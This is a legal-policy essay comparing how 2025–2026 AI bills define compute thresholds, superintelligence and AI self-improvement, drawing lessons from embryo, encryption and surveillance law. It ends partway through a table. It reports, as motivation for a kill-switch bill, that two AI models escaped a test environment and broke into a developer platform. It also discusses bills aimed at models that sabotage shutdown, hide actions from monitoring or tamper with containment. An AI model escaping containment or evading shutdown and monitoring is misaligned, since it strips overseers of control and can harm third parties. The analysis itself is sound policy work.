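The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its threshold by the price of computing power instead of the number of operations. It covers an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices, as determined by the Homeland Security secretary. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 to make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted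 Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

A price moves by itself. Suppose a rented chip does 1.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in an hour and costs $3. Then $100 million buys about 33 million hours and

3.3 × 10⁷ × 1.5 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the price of computation halves, $100 million buys 10²⁶ operations, and the threshold doubles without an amendment to the law. This keeps the bill aimed at big spenders, which helps if the purpose is to spare small firms. But a system developed with 7 × 10²⁵ operations would cost $140 million at the old price and $70 million at the new one, and the bill does not specify whether the secretary should use the price at the time of development or today's price. If the secretary uses today's price, a system could fall outside the law while becoming cheaper for others to copy.

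The word "developed" is broader than "trained" in the state laws. It could cover failed experiments, synthetic data production and perhaps the training of a teacher model. That would make distillation a less reliable way around the threshold, but it would also lead to more argument about which costs belong to which system.

The updating clause is the strongest of the five. The secretary must update the definitions of covered systems and covered companies within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward, taking into account what the systems can do and how developers make them available. Congress would not have to approve the new definitions, and the secretary seems free to add a capability test to the cost test or replace it. An agency can also defend a definition more easily in court when the law expressly tells it to define the term than when it tries to reinterpret an old one. But 90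 days is very little time to write a workable rule, and annual revisions could leave companies unsure whether a system they are planning now will be covered when they finish it.

Until the secretary changes them, the other conditions narrow the bill considerably. To be covered, a company must offer the system to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a developer that used a very powerful system only for its own research would be exempt. The emergency powers depend on what a system does, such as sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitoring, but they exclude behaviour during structured testing. The immediate reason for the bill was OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, pointed out that this incident might not have triggered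 the emergency powers, because it happened during an evaluation.

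## How bills of 2025 and 2026 define superintelligence and self-improvement

Regulators can use training compute to identify models that deserve attention, but a legislature that wants to ban superintelligence has to define it. Since September 2025, legislators and campaigners have proposed several definitions. Some compare an AI system with human beings, while a British bill compares it with the armed forces and the police. Several of the proposals also restrict AI systems that carry out AI research.

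### Comparing AI with people

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would create a programme at the Department of Energy to test "advanced" AI systems. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises federal bills, an advanced system is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The energy secretary could change this definition by rule, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it.

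The bill separately defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work by itself for long periods, outperforms people at cognitive tasks, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. This result-based definition combines several properties, so it might miss a system that outperformed people at everything but could not modify itself. That gap matters less here than it would in a criminal statute, since officials would mainly use the term to decide what to watch for.

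Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, and the published definition changed before they introduced the bill about three weeks later.

Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence". By 23 September, the sponsors were describing AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", in a release the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders,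 Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

These changes make the definition considerably harder to meet. Suppose a regulator lists 20 cognitive domains, and a model outperforms people in six, equals them in six and does worse in eight. The first wording probably covers the model, because it matches or exceeds people in 12 domains, which many would call a broad range. The later wording does not, because the model exceeds people in only six.

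Whether a model qualifies also depends on how the regulator divides the domains. Suppose the six domains where the model beats people include mathematics and programming, and the regulator splits each of those two into ten branches. The list grows from 20 domains to 38. If the model beats people in every branch, it now exceeds them in 24 domains, which is most of the list, though the model hasn't changed. The published wording also leaves open which people to compare the model with. A model might know more law than an average adult but less than a good lawyer.

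One likely reason for the change is that "match" could have covered a product already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested the model could count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people.

A definition that compares AI with people should last well in one respect, because human intelligence, like the human response to alcohol, changes very slowly. But what people can do with their tools changes faster. If "human performance" includes that of a scientist who works with AI all day, the standard rises as AI improves, and an AI system might never exceed it.

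Under the words about easy modification, a lawfully released model would become a banned system if somebody later found an easy way to make it far more capable, even if its developer had not changed it since. The European Court of Justice accepted a similar effect when it tied the legal status of unfertilised eggs to current scientific knowledge, but the penalty there was losing a patent. The sponsors' short definition of 23 September does not contain the words about easy modification.

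President Trump told his administration in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A court would still apply the act's definition, but officials would be enforcing a ban on "artificial superintelligence" while using nearly the same term for ordinary chatbots.

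Besides the ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally applies the pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the new department's secretary would adjust this figure every year. These adjustments would help keep the pause up to date but would not settle what "most domains" means.

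The Senate bill (S. 5493) and the House bill (H.R. 10538) both went to committee in September. The Associated Press gave them little chance in a Republican Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has said he will "only encourage superintelligence". Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs and could change the definition again.

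### Comparing AI with the state

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention how intelligent the system is. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the bill that Sobel introduced.

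This definition is based almost entirely on results. The draft also defines an AI system very broadly, as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. Neither definition refers to training, data or chips, so a new way of building AI would not make them obsolete. Nobody would have to count domains or choose a representative human to apply them.

The definition would cover some systems that hardly anyone would call superintelligent. Suppose a criminal gang builds a program that can only break into police dispatch systems and change tactics whenever somebody blocks it. If shutting down police communications across the country counts as serious damage to national security, the program is an "ASI system". The drafters might not mind, since they want to protect the state.

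They might mind more about the effect on defence. The ban would bind the Crown, so it would apply to the Ministry of Defence as well as to companies. A drone that adapts in combat and can get past British air defences arguably has the ability to "circumvent" the armed forces, even if the armed forces own it. A court could avoid this result by reading the definition in light of its purpose, but the wording does not exclude such a drone.

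The definition also depends on how strong the authorities are. If the police install better defences, the gang's program may no longer meet it. If the government cuts its cybersecurity budget, a program that was lawful last year may become unlawful. This is sensible in a law about national security, because the danger depends on both the program and the defences against it. But it also means that a system's legality can depend on facts about the intelligence services that its developer cannot know.

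It would also be very hard to show in advance that a system met the definition. The direct test would be to let the system try to defeat the government, which no regulator could allow, just as none could allow an unusual embryo to be placed in a womb as a test. Embryo regulators can examine an embryo's structure instead, but AI regulators would have to rely on simulations and tests of narrower abilities, which is roughly what the rest of the bill provides for.

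### Naming the precursors

The draft regulates three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence:

- Resources are essential inputs that can be measured "by reference to quantity, capacity or throughput". The Home Secretary must list compute as one.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.
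- Accelerants are technical goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research and development.

The clause on resources assumes that superintelligence will need a lot of specialised hardware. It defines compute as the capacity of chips and other devices "designed or configured primarily" to speed up AI work. The word "configured" would bring in a warehouse of gaming chips set up to train a model. The definition would probably not cover thousands of home computers that each lend a little time to a shared training run, because their owners mainly use them for other things.

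The draft would make large suppliers of compute keep a register of their customers and report anyone who uses more than a certain proportion of the supplier's capacity, to be set by the Home Secretary. The laws in California and New York instead set a number of operations. If the proportion were 5 per cent, a supplier with 2,000 chips would have to report a customer using 150 of them, while a supplier with 400,000 chips would not have to report one using 15,000. The Home Secretary could still ask to see the larger supplier's register, but no report would prompt the request.

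The draft assumes that dangerous abilities will improve visibly before superintelligence arrives. That would give a regulator a warning, but it might come too late if a single training run produced a very large jump. The draft also requires developers to filter their training data and to avoid rewarding dangerous behaviour during training, which fits the way companies make models today. Its list of training methods includes "other optimisation processes", a catch-all phrase much like the one in British embryo law.

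The list of skills could also cover much more than the drafters intended. An activity designed to produce "a material improvement" in one of them counts as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a sentence of up to life imprisonment. One of the skills is obtaining or directing enough money, without meaningful human control, to buy services or infrastructure. A bank that improves its automated trading system seems to be covered. An exemption for ordinary commercial systems would help, but it would have to distinguish a trading program from a general model that had learned to trade.

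The draft would let the Home Secretary add resources, skills and accelerants by regulation. Both Houses would have to approve a new skill or accelerant, whereas a new resource would take effect unless either House objected. But changing the definition of superintelligence itself would require another act of Parliament.

This division seems sensible, because the list of precursors is the part most likely to go out of date and the definition by outcome is the part least likely to. Ministers also have less freedom to do nothing than under section 1(6) of the embryo act, which they do not seem to have used for embryo models. The Home Secretary must list the first precursors, and must review the reasons for the training rules at least every six months.

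The Home Secretary also has an emergency power that does not depend on anybody having broken the law. If a listed skill in a system reaches or approaches a dangerous level, the Home Secretary can order the developer to stop for up to six months, and can renew the order. The power covers only listed skills, so both Houses would have to approve adding a new kind of dangerous ability to the list before the Home Secretary could use the power against it.

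The Commons set the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted that it had no government backing and was unlikely to get much further. The government had also recently rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI models. Few bills introduced by individual MPs become law without the government's help.

### AI that develops AI

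The British draft contains the most detailed wording on AI systems that do AI research. It bans work towards "enabling AI systems acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent". Its long list of examples includes choosing research hypotheses, designing and training models, producing training data, writing the reward mechanisms used in training, and designing AI chips. Because these are only examples, the ban could cover a new kind of research task without an amendment. Anyone who intentionally does this work could go to prison for life.

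This wording also avoids the weakness in definitions of self-improvement that require a system to alter *itself*. It would cover a model that designs a separate, better model, as well as a group of models that divide the work.

The ban depends mostly on the meaning of "material autonomy". A system has it if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage. So if a person approves them before each material stage, the work is lawful, however much of it the AI does.

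The draft does not specify how careful the approval under that exception must be. In the clause on skills, human involvement does not count if it is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on research has no such wording. A company could therefore argue that an engineer approved a 300-page plan by clicking "approve" without reading it. A court might reject that argument based on the act's purpose, but judges usually hesitate to interpret a criminal law broadly when the crime carries a life sentence. Adding the same wording to the clause on research would largely fix the problem.

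Casar has described the American bill's provision on AI research in more than one way. He said in the 23 September release that the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". On a press call that day, he said it targeted "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The Standard describes restrictions on systems that "could help create" superintelligence.

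These phrases would cover very different things. An AI that writes half the code for its successor helps to create it, but does not work without human input. Whether it works "instead of humans" depends on whether one considers only its half or the whole project. A developer could escape a ban that used the phrase "without human input" by giving a person some minor role, while a ban that used "could help" might cover an ordinary programming assistant. A court would apply the wording of the act, not the sponsors' descriptions, but the descriptions show how much a few words can change a ban's scope.

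*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, "by its sponsors' own account". The sponsors' release gives this objection some support, since it says that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and "automate research to build smarter AI", and presents the bill as the response.

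The bill would be over-inclusive if its sponsors wanted only to prevent superintelligence, because it bans abilities that current models have. But they also want an immediate pause, which would achieve nothing if it affected no existing work. The objection is stronger when applied to how the bill is presented, because a voter who hears of a "superintelligence ban" may not expect it to affect present models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but that later versions of these chatbots could face federal reviews and restrictions.

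Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to ban recursively self-improving models directly through his Human Control Over AI Act. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary he gave CNBC in September, before the bill's text was available to Stan. The bill would also outlaw any model that, without being told to, rewrites its "core objectives" or tampers with its containment or shutdown controls. Developers could resume such work only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved it.

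The second half of that ban is clearer than the first. Investigators can often tell whether a model has disabled its own shutdown control, because there is a control to inspect. A model's "core objectives" are harder to find, since they arise from billions of numbers set in training and are not written down in one place. The summary also leaves open whether a model that trains a successor is improving *itself*, as "recursively self-improve" implies.

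If the ban covered harmless work, such as a small program that tunes its own settings, Khanna's agency could approve it. The agency could not use its approval power to stop work that the ban had missed, but it would also license the training of frontier models, which would give it another way to intervene.

In June 2026 Representative Brad Sherman, another California Democrat, proposed widening a defined term in a much longer bill to include any AI process that "may possess" certain properties (Sherman, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). One is the ability to threaten the continuity of government. Another is "one or more indicator properties of ambition", which include "recursively self-improving AI", hacking, and deception in pursuit of uncontrollable goals.

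The amendment does not define any of these words. It also treats self-improvement as a sign of ambition, although a program can improve itself because its developer told it to. Under self-awareness, it lists the capacity to keep and use "an internal model of itself over time". A self-driving car does something like that when it tracks its own position and speed. Because the text also says "may possess" and "one or more", it would cover a great many ordinary systems. It would miss little, but officials could not use it to tell which systems deserved attention.

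### Outcomes or precursors

The argument for defining superintelligence by its outcome is that nobody knows how it will be built, if it is built at all. A law that named current methods could miss later ones, as British law nearly missed cloned embryos. An outcome-based definition is also harder to evade. A company can avoid a compute threshold by training a smaller model for longer or copying a larger one, but changing its training methods would not exempt it from a ban on systems able to overthrow the government.

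People must be able to know what a criminal law forbids before they act. A researcher starting a project knows how many chips she has ordered and what task she is giving the model, but she does not know whether the resulting system will be able to defeat the police. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and German constitutional law has a similar requirement.

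This problem is especially acute with the British definition. If a system could render the police and armed forces ineffective, the authorities might no longer be able to enforce the ban against it. The law therefore has to apply before such a system exists, which means naming things that come earlier, such as chips, dangerous skills and kinds of research, and those terms can go out of date.

The draft's headline definition, based on outcome, explains the law's purpose, but in practice most cases would depend on the precursors. A person can commit the main offence by disregarding a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to develop it. The draft presumes such a risk whenever someone's work has materially improved one of the listed precursor skills. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the person acted unreasonably, but might never need to show how close the system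 was to defeating the state.

An international agreement proposed in November 2025 takes this further. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Khanna consulted about his bill, drafted it for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI that is superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone who developed AI beyond the agreement's limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a particular model met the definition.

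The main limit would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. MIRI's team recognised that better training methods would make any such limit less effective, so it proposed restricting research on more efficient training. The restrictions would also cover research on training with consumer hardware or widely scattered computers, which inspectors would struggle to find.

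This approach deals directly with the main way a compute threshold goes out of date, since it tries to stop the techniques from improving. The drawbacks are serious, because governments would have to supervise ideas as well as machines, and much of the research in question also makes harmless AI cheaper. In the United States, restricting the publication of research would probably face the free-speech objection that Daniel Bernstein raised against the export rules on his encryption program.

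The research restrictions are also partly technique-based. They work best if superintelligence is developed through large-scale training, and somebody would have to keep adding restricted subjects as the field changed. The agreement would have a technical body revise the limits so that governments would not have to negotiate a new treaty each time. The team acknowledged that advances in AI, or new ways of developing it, could still make the agreement less effective.

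## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most proposals on superintelligence leave a number, a list or a definition for somebody to update later. Earlier laws give some idea of how long that takes. The delays in the table usually run from the date when a court, an official or a researcher made the problem public. For post-quantum cryptography, the delay runs from the date when officials adopted the list, because the list already omitted published methods.

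| Law | Kind of definition | New technique | Direction of failure | Who repaired it | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, cloned embryos in the womb | Technique-based | Cell nuclear replacement (CNR) | Under-inclusive | Parliament | 19 days (November to December 2001) |
| UK, cloned embryos in the laboratory | Technique-based | CNR | Under-inclusive | Court of Appeal, confirmed by the House of Lords | 64 days, or 16 months to the final ruling |
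| UK, hybrid embryos | Result-based, as the Lords read it | Human nucleus in an animal egg | Unclear | Parliament | About 3 years 9 months (2006 to 2009) |
| UK, embryo models | Result-based, plus a catch-all phrase for eggs | Blastoids | Possibly under-inclusive | Nobody yet | Open since 2021 |
| Australia, embryo models | Result-based | Blastoids | Over-inclusive, in many scientists' view | Licensing committee, by applying the text | 4 months to a decision, 28 to a licence |
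| Germany, cloning ban | Result-based | CNR with an edited nucleus | Under-inclusive | Nobody yet | Open since 1998 |
| EU, patents on embryos | Result-based | Unfertilised eggs made to divide | Over-inclusive | Court of Justice | 3 years 2 months (2011 to 2014) |
| US, encryption as a munition | Result-based | Civilian encryption software | Over-inclusive | President and agencies | 7 years 7 months (1992 to 2000) |
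| US, asymmetric encryption | Technique-based list | Post-quantum algorithms | Under-inclusive | Wassenaar members, then an agency | 20 years 5 months (1998 to 2019) |
| EU and US states, training compute | Measured threshold | Reinforcement learning, distillation | Both | Nobody yet | Open since about 2024 |

### What decided the speed of repair

The 19 days understate how long Parliament took to act. Dolly the sheep was already five years old, and for much of that time ministers had believed the law had no gap. Once the High Court exposed the gap, the government and the campaigners who had sued it both wanted to stop anyone cloning a baby, and a single sentence of legislation could do that. Agreement does not guarantee speed, though, as the British phone rule took nearly two years and eight months to change even though hardly anybody defended filming at the wheel.

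Governments were slowest to fix gaps that troubled few people in practice. The German government described a serious gap in 1998, but no laboratory is known to have exploited it, and the Bundestag has left it open. Most products with post-quantum encryption were on the American control list anyway because they also contained a symmetric cipher.

Writing the new text usually took little of the time. Once the Wassenaar members had agreed on the post-quantum algorithms, the United States put the change into force in less than six months. At the British embryo regulator, the HFEA, a consultation delayed the decision on hybrids until September 2007. According to a chronology from the Select Committee on Science and Technology, the regulator's scientific advisers had concluded in April 2006 that hybrids should count as human embryos. Its ethics and law committee agreed in May, and a legal opinion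 arrived in July, four months before the first licence applications. The HFEA still would not consider the applications until it had held the consultation. Its chief executive, Angela McNab, told the committee that its resources were limited and that it had to choose which foreseeable problems to prepare for.

Whether a law defined its subject by technique or by result seems to have affected whether it covered too little or too much, more than how quickly it was fixed. Both technique-based definitions in the table left something out, while the result-based ones erred in both directions. The table includes only a few laws, all of which ran into trouble, so it cannot show how often each kind of definition fails.

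### The debate over technology-neutral law

Lawyers discuss this problem in terms of technology neutrality, the idea that a law should refer to purposes and effects instead of particular technologies. Reed pointed out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) that the term has several meanings. Some people want a law to treat today's rival products alike, while others want it to keep working when somebody invents a new one.

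*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops 2006) describes a trade-off between making legislation abstract enough to last and giving people enough legal certainty. The right balance depends on the law's goal, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. Koops suggests writing rules at several levels and combining abstract rules with concrete ones that are evaluated periodically. The British superintelligence draft roughly follows this approach, putting an abstract definition in the act and lists of precursors in regulations.

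Sometimes a neutral rule is not yet workable. Bennett Moses gives the example of the American Radio Act of 1927. Engineers could then prevent interference only by giving each station its own frequency, so Congress based the law on exclusive frequencies. Techniques dating from the 1940s let several transmitters share a frequency. A law that banned interference without specifying a method would have stayed suitable for longer, but broadcasters in 1927 could not have learned from it how to avoid interference.

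Bennett Moses therefore trusts institutions more than the wording of statutes. A legislature can set a fairly general goal and leave the details to an agency, while judges interpret the law according to its purpose and law reform bodies look for mismatches between the law and new technology. She proposed that these bodies list everything a new technology makes possible, then check whether each existing rule applies and whether its purpose suggests that it should. She admits that doing this thoroughly might take a professional lifetime, but experience would narrow the search.

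Her 2007 account relied on American courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so an agency that is meant to update a definition needs a statute that expressly gives it the power. American courts today are also less willing than the Law Lords were to extend a text to something its words do not plainly cover.

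The law professor Paul Ohm, by contrast, argued in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010) that Congress should often name specific technologies in surveillance laws. A law about telephones does not authorise officials to monitor the internet, so they have to return to Congress and make their case. He called this a "technology sunset", because the law expires when the technology changes instead of on a fixed date.

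Ohm's main example is a 1978 law on foreign intelligence, which put fewer restrictions on intercepting calls carried by satellite than by cable. Officials said nearly all calls across the oceans had gone by satellite in 1978 and had since moved to cable, so the law now protected foreigners it was never meant to protect. Congress largely removed the distinction in 2007 and 2008. But critics, including David Kris, later a senior Justice Department official, replied that cables had also carried a large share of those calls in 1978. If they were right, Congress may have had good reason for the distinction. Ohm did not settle the history, but he thought Congress might have examined it more carefully if it had not treated neutrality as a principle.

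Ohm's proposal depends on a broader rule that still applies when the specific one does not. For surveillance, he relied on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The offence of careless driving served a similar purpose in the British phone case. After the High Court's cloning ruling, by contrast, no other law stopped anyone from placing a cloned embryo in a woman, so Parliament had to act at once.

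Later experience counts against the idea that Congress will revise a law once it becomes outdated. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) observes that parts of a 1986 law on access to electronic communications are decades out of date, and that the Fourth Amendment "cannot do all the work alone". In *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, Cooper (2026) calls for technology-neutral rules instead.

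Ohm's argument also has a problem when applied to AI. He wanted to restrain officials, who have to ask for a new law to use a new surveillance technique. An AI company gains freedom when a definition goes out of date, so it has no reason to ask for a new one.

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword describes the general problem as keeping regulation connected to technology. His *Rights, regulation, and the technological revolution* lists connection as one of four challenges, alongside effectiveness, legitimacy and compliance. A later chapter, *Regulatory connection II* (Brownsword and Goodwin, 2012), ties connection to whether regulation can be sustained as technology changes. Distinguishing the four challenges helps describe cases like the American munitions entry, which stayed connected to cryptography for years while its legitimacy suffered.

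*Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) adds that technology can support or replace legal rules. The shutdown controls in the AI Kill Switch Act are an example. A working switch stops a system however the law classifies it, but someone still has to define which systems must have one.

### Six drafting devices and what they cost

A catch-all phrase is easy to add and can cover new techniques without anyone having to act, but it usually makes only one part of a sentence open-ended. The British definition includes "any other process" but still requires an egg. American copyright law covers copies made by any method "now known or later developed", but requires a copy to be a material object. Drafters can test such a phrase by asking whether a new technique could do without any of the other things the sentence mentions.

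Catch-all phrases can also cover too much. The US law against computer hacking lists several kinds of computer and adds "other high speed data processing device". In 2005 a federal appeals court read this phrase to include every mobile phone and iPod. That reading may be sensible, but it greatly widened a criminal law without a vote in Congress.

Using an existing power to extend a definition is quicker than passing a new act, but somebody has to want to use it. British ministers do not appear to have used their power to widen the definition of an embryo, whereas American officials used a similar power over wiretapping. A 1994 act required telecommunications carriers to build networks that the police could tap with legal authority. The hearings had concentrated on digital telephone networks, but in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband and many internet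 calls at the Justice Department's request, over objections from groups representing libraries and universities. No comparable body has pressed British ministers to class blastoids as embryos. A legislature could reduce this dependence on outside pressure by requiring the minister to decide by a certain date whether to extend the definition, and to give reasons.

Ohm objects that such extensions go beyond the evidence the legislature considered. This objection is serious when the power can be used to make networks easier to tap or to extend a crime punishable by life imprisonment. It is weaker when the extension only requires a few more companies to publish a safety report.

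A regularly revised list gives people the most certainty, since an exporter can check whether an algorithm is on it. But regular meetings do not ensure that anyone checks each entry. The Wassenaar members revise their lists frequently, yet they left the asymmetric algorithms unchanged for 20 years. American court rules from the 1930s listed the "documents, papers, books, accounts, letters" and other things that one side in a lawsuit could demand from the other, and rule-makers did not add computer data until 1970. Each revision can also introduce mistakes, as the American export bureau found in 2020. Bennett Moses recommends defining a general term and adding examples that are expressly not exhaustive, which would let the term cover new items between revisions.

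A purpose clause, which states what an act is for, helps judges decide how the act applies to something new. It could have settled the hardest question in the British cloning case, whether Parliament had meant to ban all cloning or only the one method it described. But legislators may support the same text for different reasons, and Bennett Moses notes that naming a specific technology may then be the only compromise available. To write a purpose clause for the 2003 phone rule, drafters would have had to choose between stopping calls and keeping drivers' eyes on the road. If they had chosen stopping calls, Barreto could still have filmed. A purpose clause also helps less before a textualist judge or in a criminal statute.

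An expiry date forces the legislature to look at a definition again, whereas the legislature can ignore a review. The American permission to export 56-bit encryption was due to expire at the end of 1998, and officials announced more generous terms that September. The American rider on embryo research works partly the same way, since its yearly renewal gave Congress an easy opportunity to add cells other than eggs and sperm to its definition.

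A law with an expiry date can lapse before a replacement is ready. Congress set its 2007 surveillance act to expire after six months because it had rushed the act, which then expired before Congress passed the replacement in 2008. A law restricting dangerous AI would be safer if it kept the old definition in force until the legislature voted on a new one, though this would remove most of the pressure to vote.

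A temporary ban can use a rough definition because its mistakes should last only until someone writes a better text, but that can take years. The British cloning act of 2001, which Parliament passed as an emergency measure with no expiry date, lasted almost eight years. It did little damage because it did not restrict research. The 27-month pause on blastoid work at Monash University did more damage.

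The pause in the American bill to ban superintelligence could last for years, because it would end only after Congress had funded a new department and the department had finished its rules. The bill's temporary definition would then need nearly as much care as a permanent one.

### What carries over to AI

A legal threshold can go out of date even if its wording stays clear. Bennett Moses gives the example of American states that let farmers claim for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Fencing a large area was expensive, so these laws kept land open for grazing. Then barbed wire made fences cheap, and the laws no longer had that effect. Training compute thresholds have a similar problem when training methods improve.

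The speed of change in AI is harder for a legislature to cope with. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models up to 2023. Britain took about 94.5 months to get from the High Court's cloning ruling to a new definition of an embryo. In that time, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of

2^(94.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 3,600.

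A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 3 × 10²² at the end. If the halving time were 14 months, the slow end of the estimate, the requirement would fall to about 9 × 10²³, which is less than a tenth of the European threshold. Over 19 days, even the faster rate would lower the requirement by only about 5 per cent. Nobody knows whether progress will continue at either rate, but delays in updating a definition that were tolerable in embryo law could leave a compute threshold almost useless.

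AI developers also have more reason to stay outside the law's wording than embryo researchers did. The Monash scientists themselves asked the regulator about blastoids, and the British teams working on hybrids applied for licences when it was unclear whether they needed them. The argument that cloned embryos fell outside the act came from opponents of the research. Emily Jackson, writing for the Progress Educational Trust after the Lords' ruling, expected more lawsuits that relied on mismatches between the 1990 wording and later science. Licensed researchers had little reason to look for such gaps, because a licence gave them legal protection and public respectability.

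Encryption is a closer comparison for AI. Companies wanted to sell abroad, and supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its code in printed books because the export rules exempted printed material. AI developers adopted reinforcement learning and distillation mainly to get better or cheaper models, so the current gaps in legal definitions are mostly accidental. How hard companies look for gaps will probably depend on how burdensome the rules are. Few would redesign a model to avoid publishing a report, but many might do so to avoid a ban.

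Outsiders can see some parts of AI development better than others. A very large training run needs a data centre, which is hard to hide, but distillation takes much less hardware, and experiments inside a company may leave no trace outsiders could find. Nobody can reliably work out a model's training compute from the finished model, whereas an encryption program's key length can usually be found by anyone with a copy. To notice that a definition had stopped working, a regulator would need access to the AI developer's records, but in the embryo cases it could often learn this from a licence application or a scientific paper.

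As far as anyone knows, none of the gaps in the table led to serious harm, partly because the techniques were difficult or immature. Nobody in 2001 could reliably have cloned a baby, whatever the law allowed, and no one has yet shown that an embryo model could become one. These cases therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a dangerous technique works before the law covers it.

Whether harm can be undone varies within each field. A laboratory can destroy a cloned embryo, but nobody could undo the birth of a cloned child. The emergency act of 2001 applied at the last step before a pregnancy. Published encryption code cannot be recalled, which is one reason export controls on it were hard to maintain. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's parameters, other people can keep copies even if the legal definition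 is later corrected.

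## Testing definitions of AI self-improvement against foreseeable techniques

Several ways for AI to improve AI are already in use or easy to foresee, so a drafter can try a definition on them before it becomes law. The exercise below does this with four sample definitions. They are original illustrations and come from no bill, though politicians and companies have used similar words:

- The parameter definition: "an AI system that changes its own parameters".
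- The successor definition: "an AI system that develops its successor without human involvement".
- The pace definition: "a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, attributable to AI".
- The share definition: "AI systems lead more than 25 per cent of a developer's AI research".

Suppose the law's purpose is to alert a regulator when AI systems take over the work of making AI more capable, while people can still follow that work and stop it. The exercise applies each definition to six developments:

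- AI writes the training code, and people approve it before anyone runs it.
- A model's parameters stay fixed while its tools and memory improve. After each task it saves notes on what worked and small programs it can use again.
- AI produces the training material. A model writes thousands of programming problems, with programs that check the answers, and the developer trains the next model on them.
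- A model keeps learning in use. Every night a program adjusts its parameters according to how the day's work went.
- AI designs chips, or rewrites the low-level code that tells chips how to do the arithmetic, so that training costs less.
- A researcher uses ordinary automated tuning. She lists 200 combinations of settings, and a simple program tries them all overnight and keeps the best.

The law should not cover ordinary tuning, since engineers have long done it and regulators learn nothing from it. The other five techniques deserve attention once they have a large effect.

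| Development | Parameter definition | Successor definition | Pace definition | Share definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes the code, people approve it | Misses | Misses | Covers, if the pace doubles | Probably covers |
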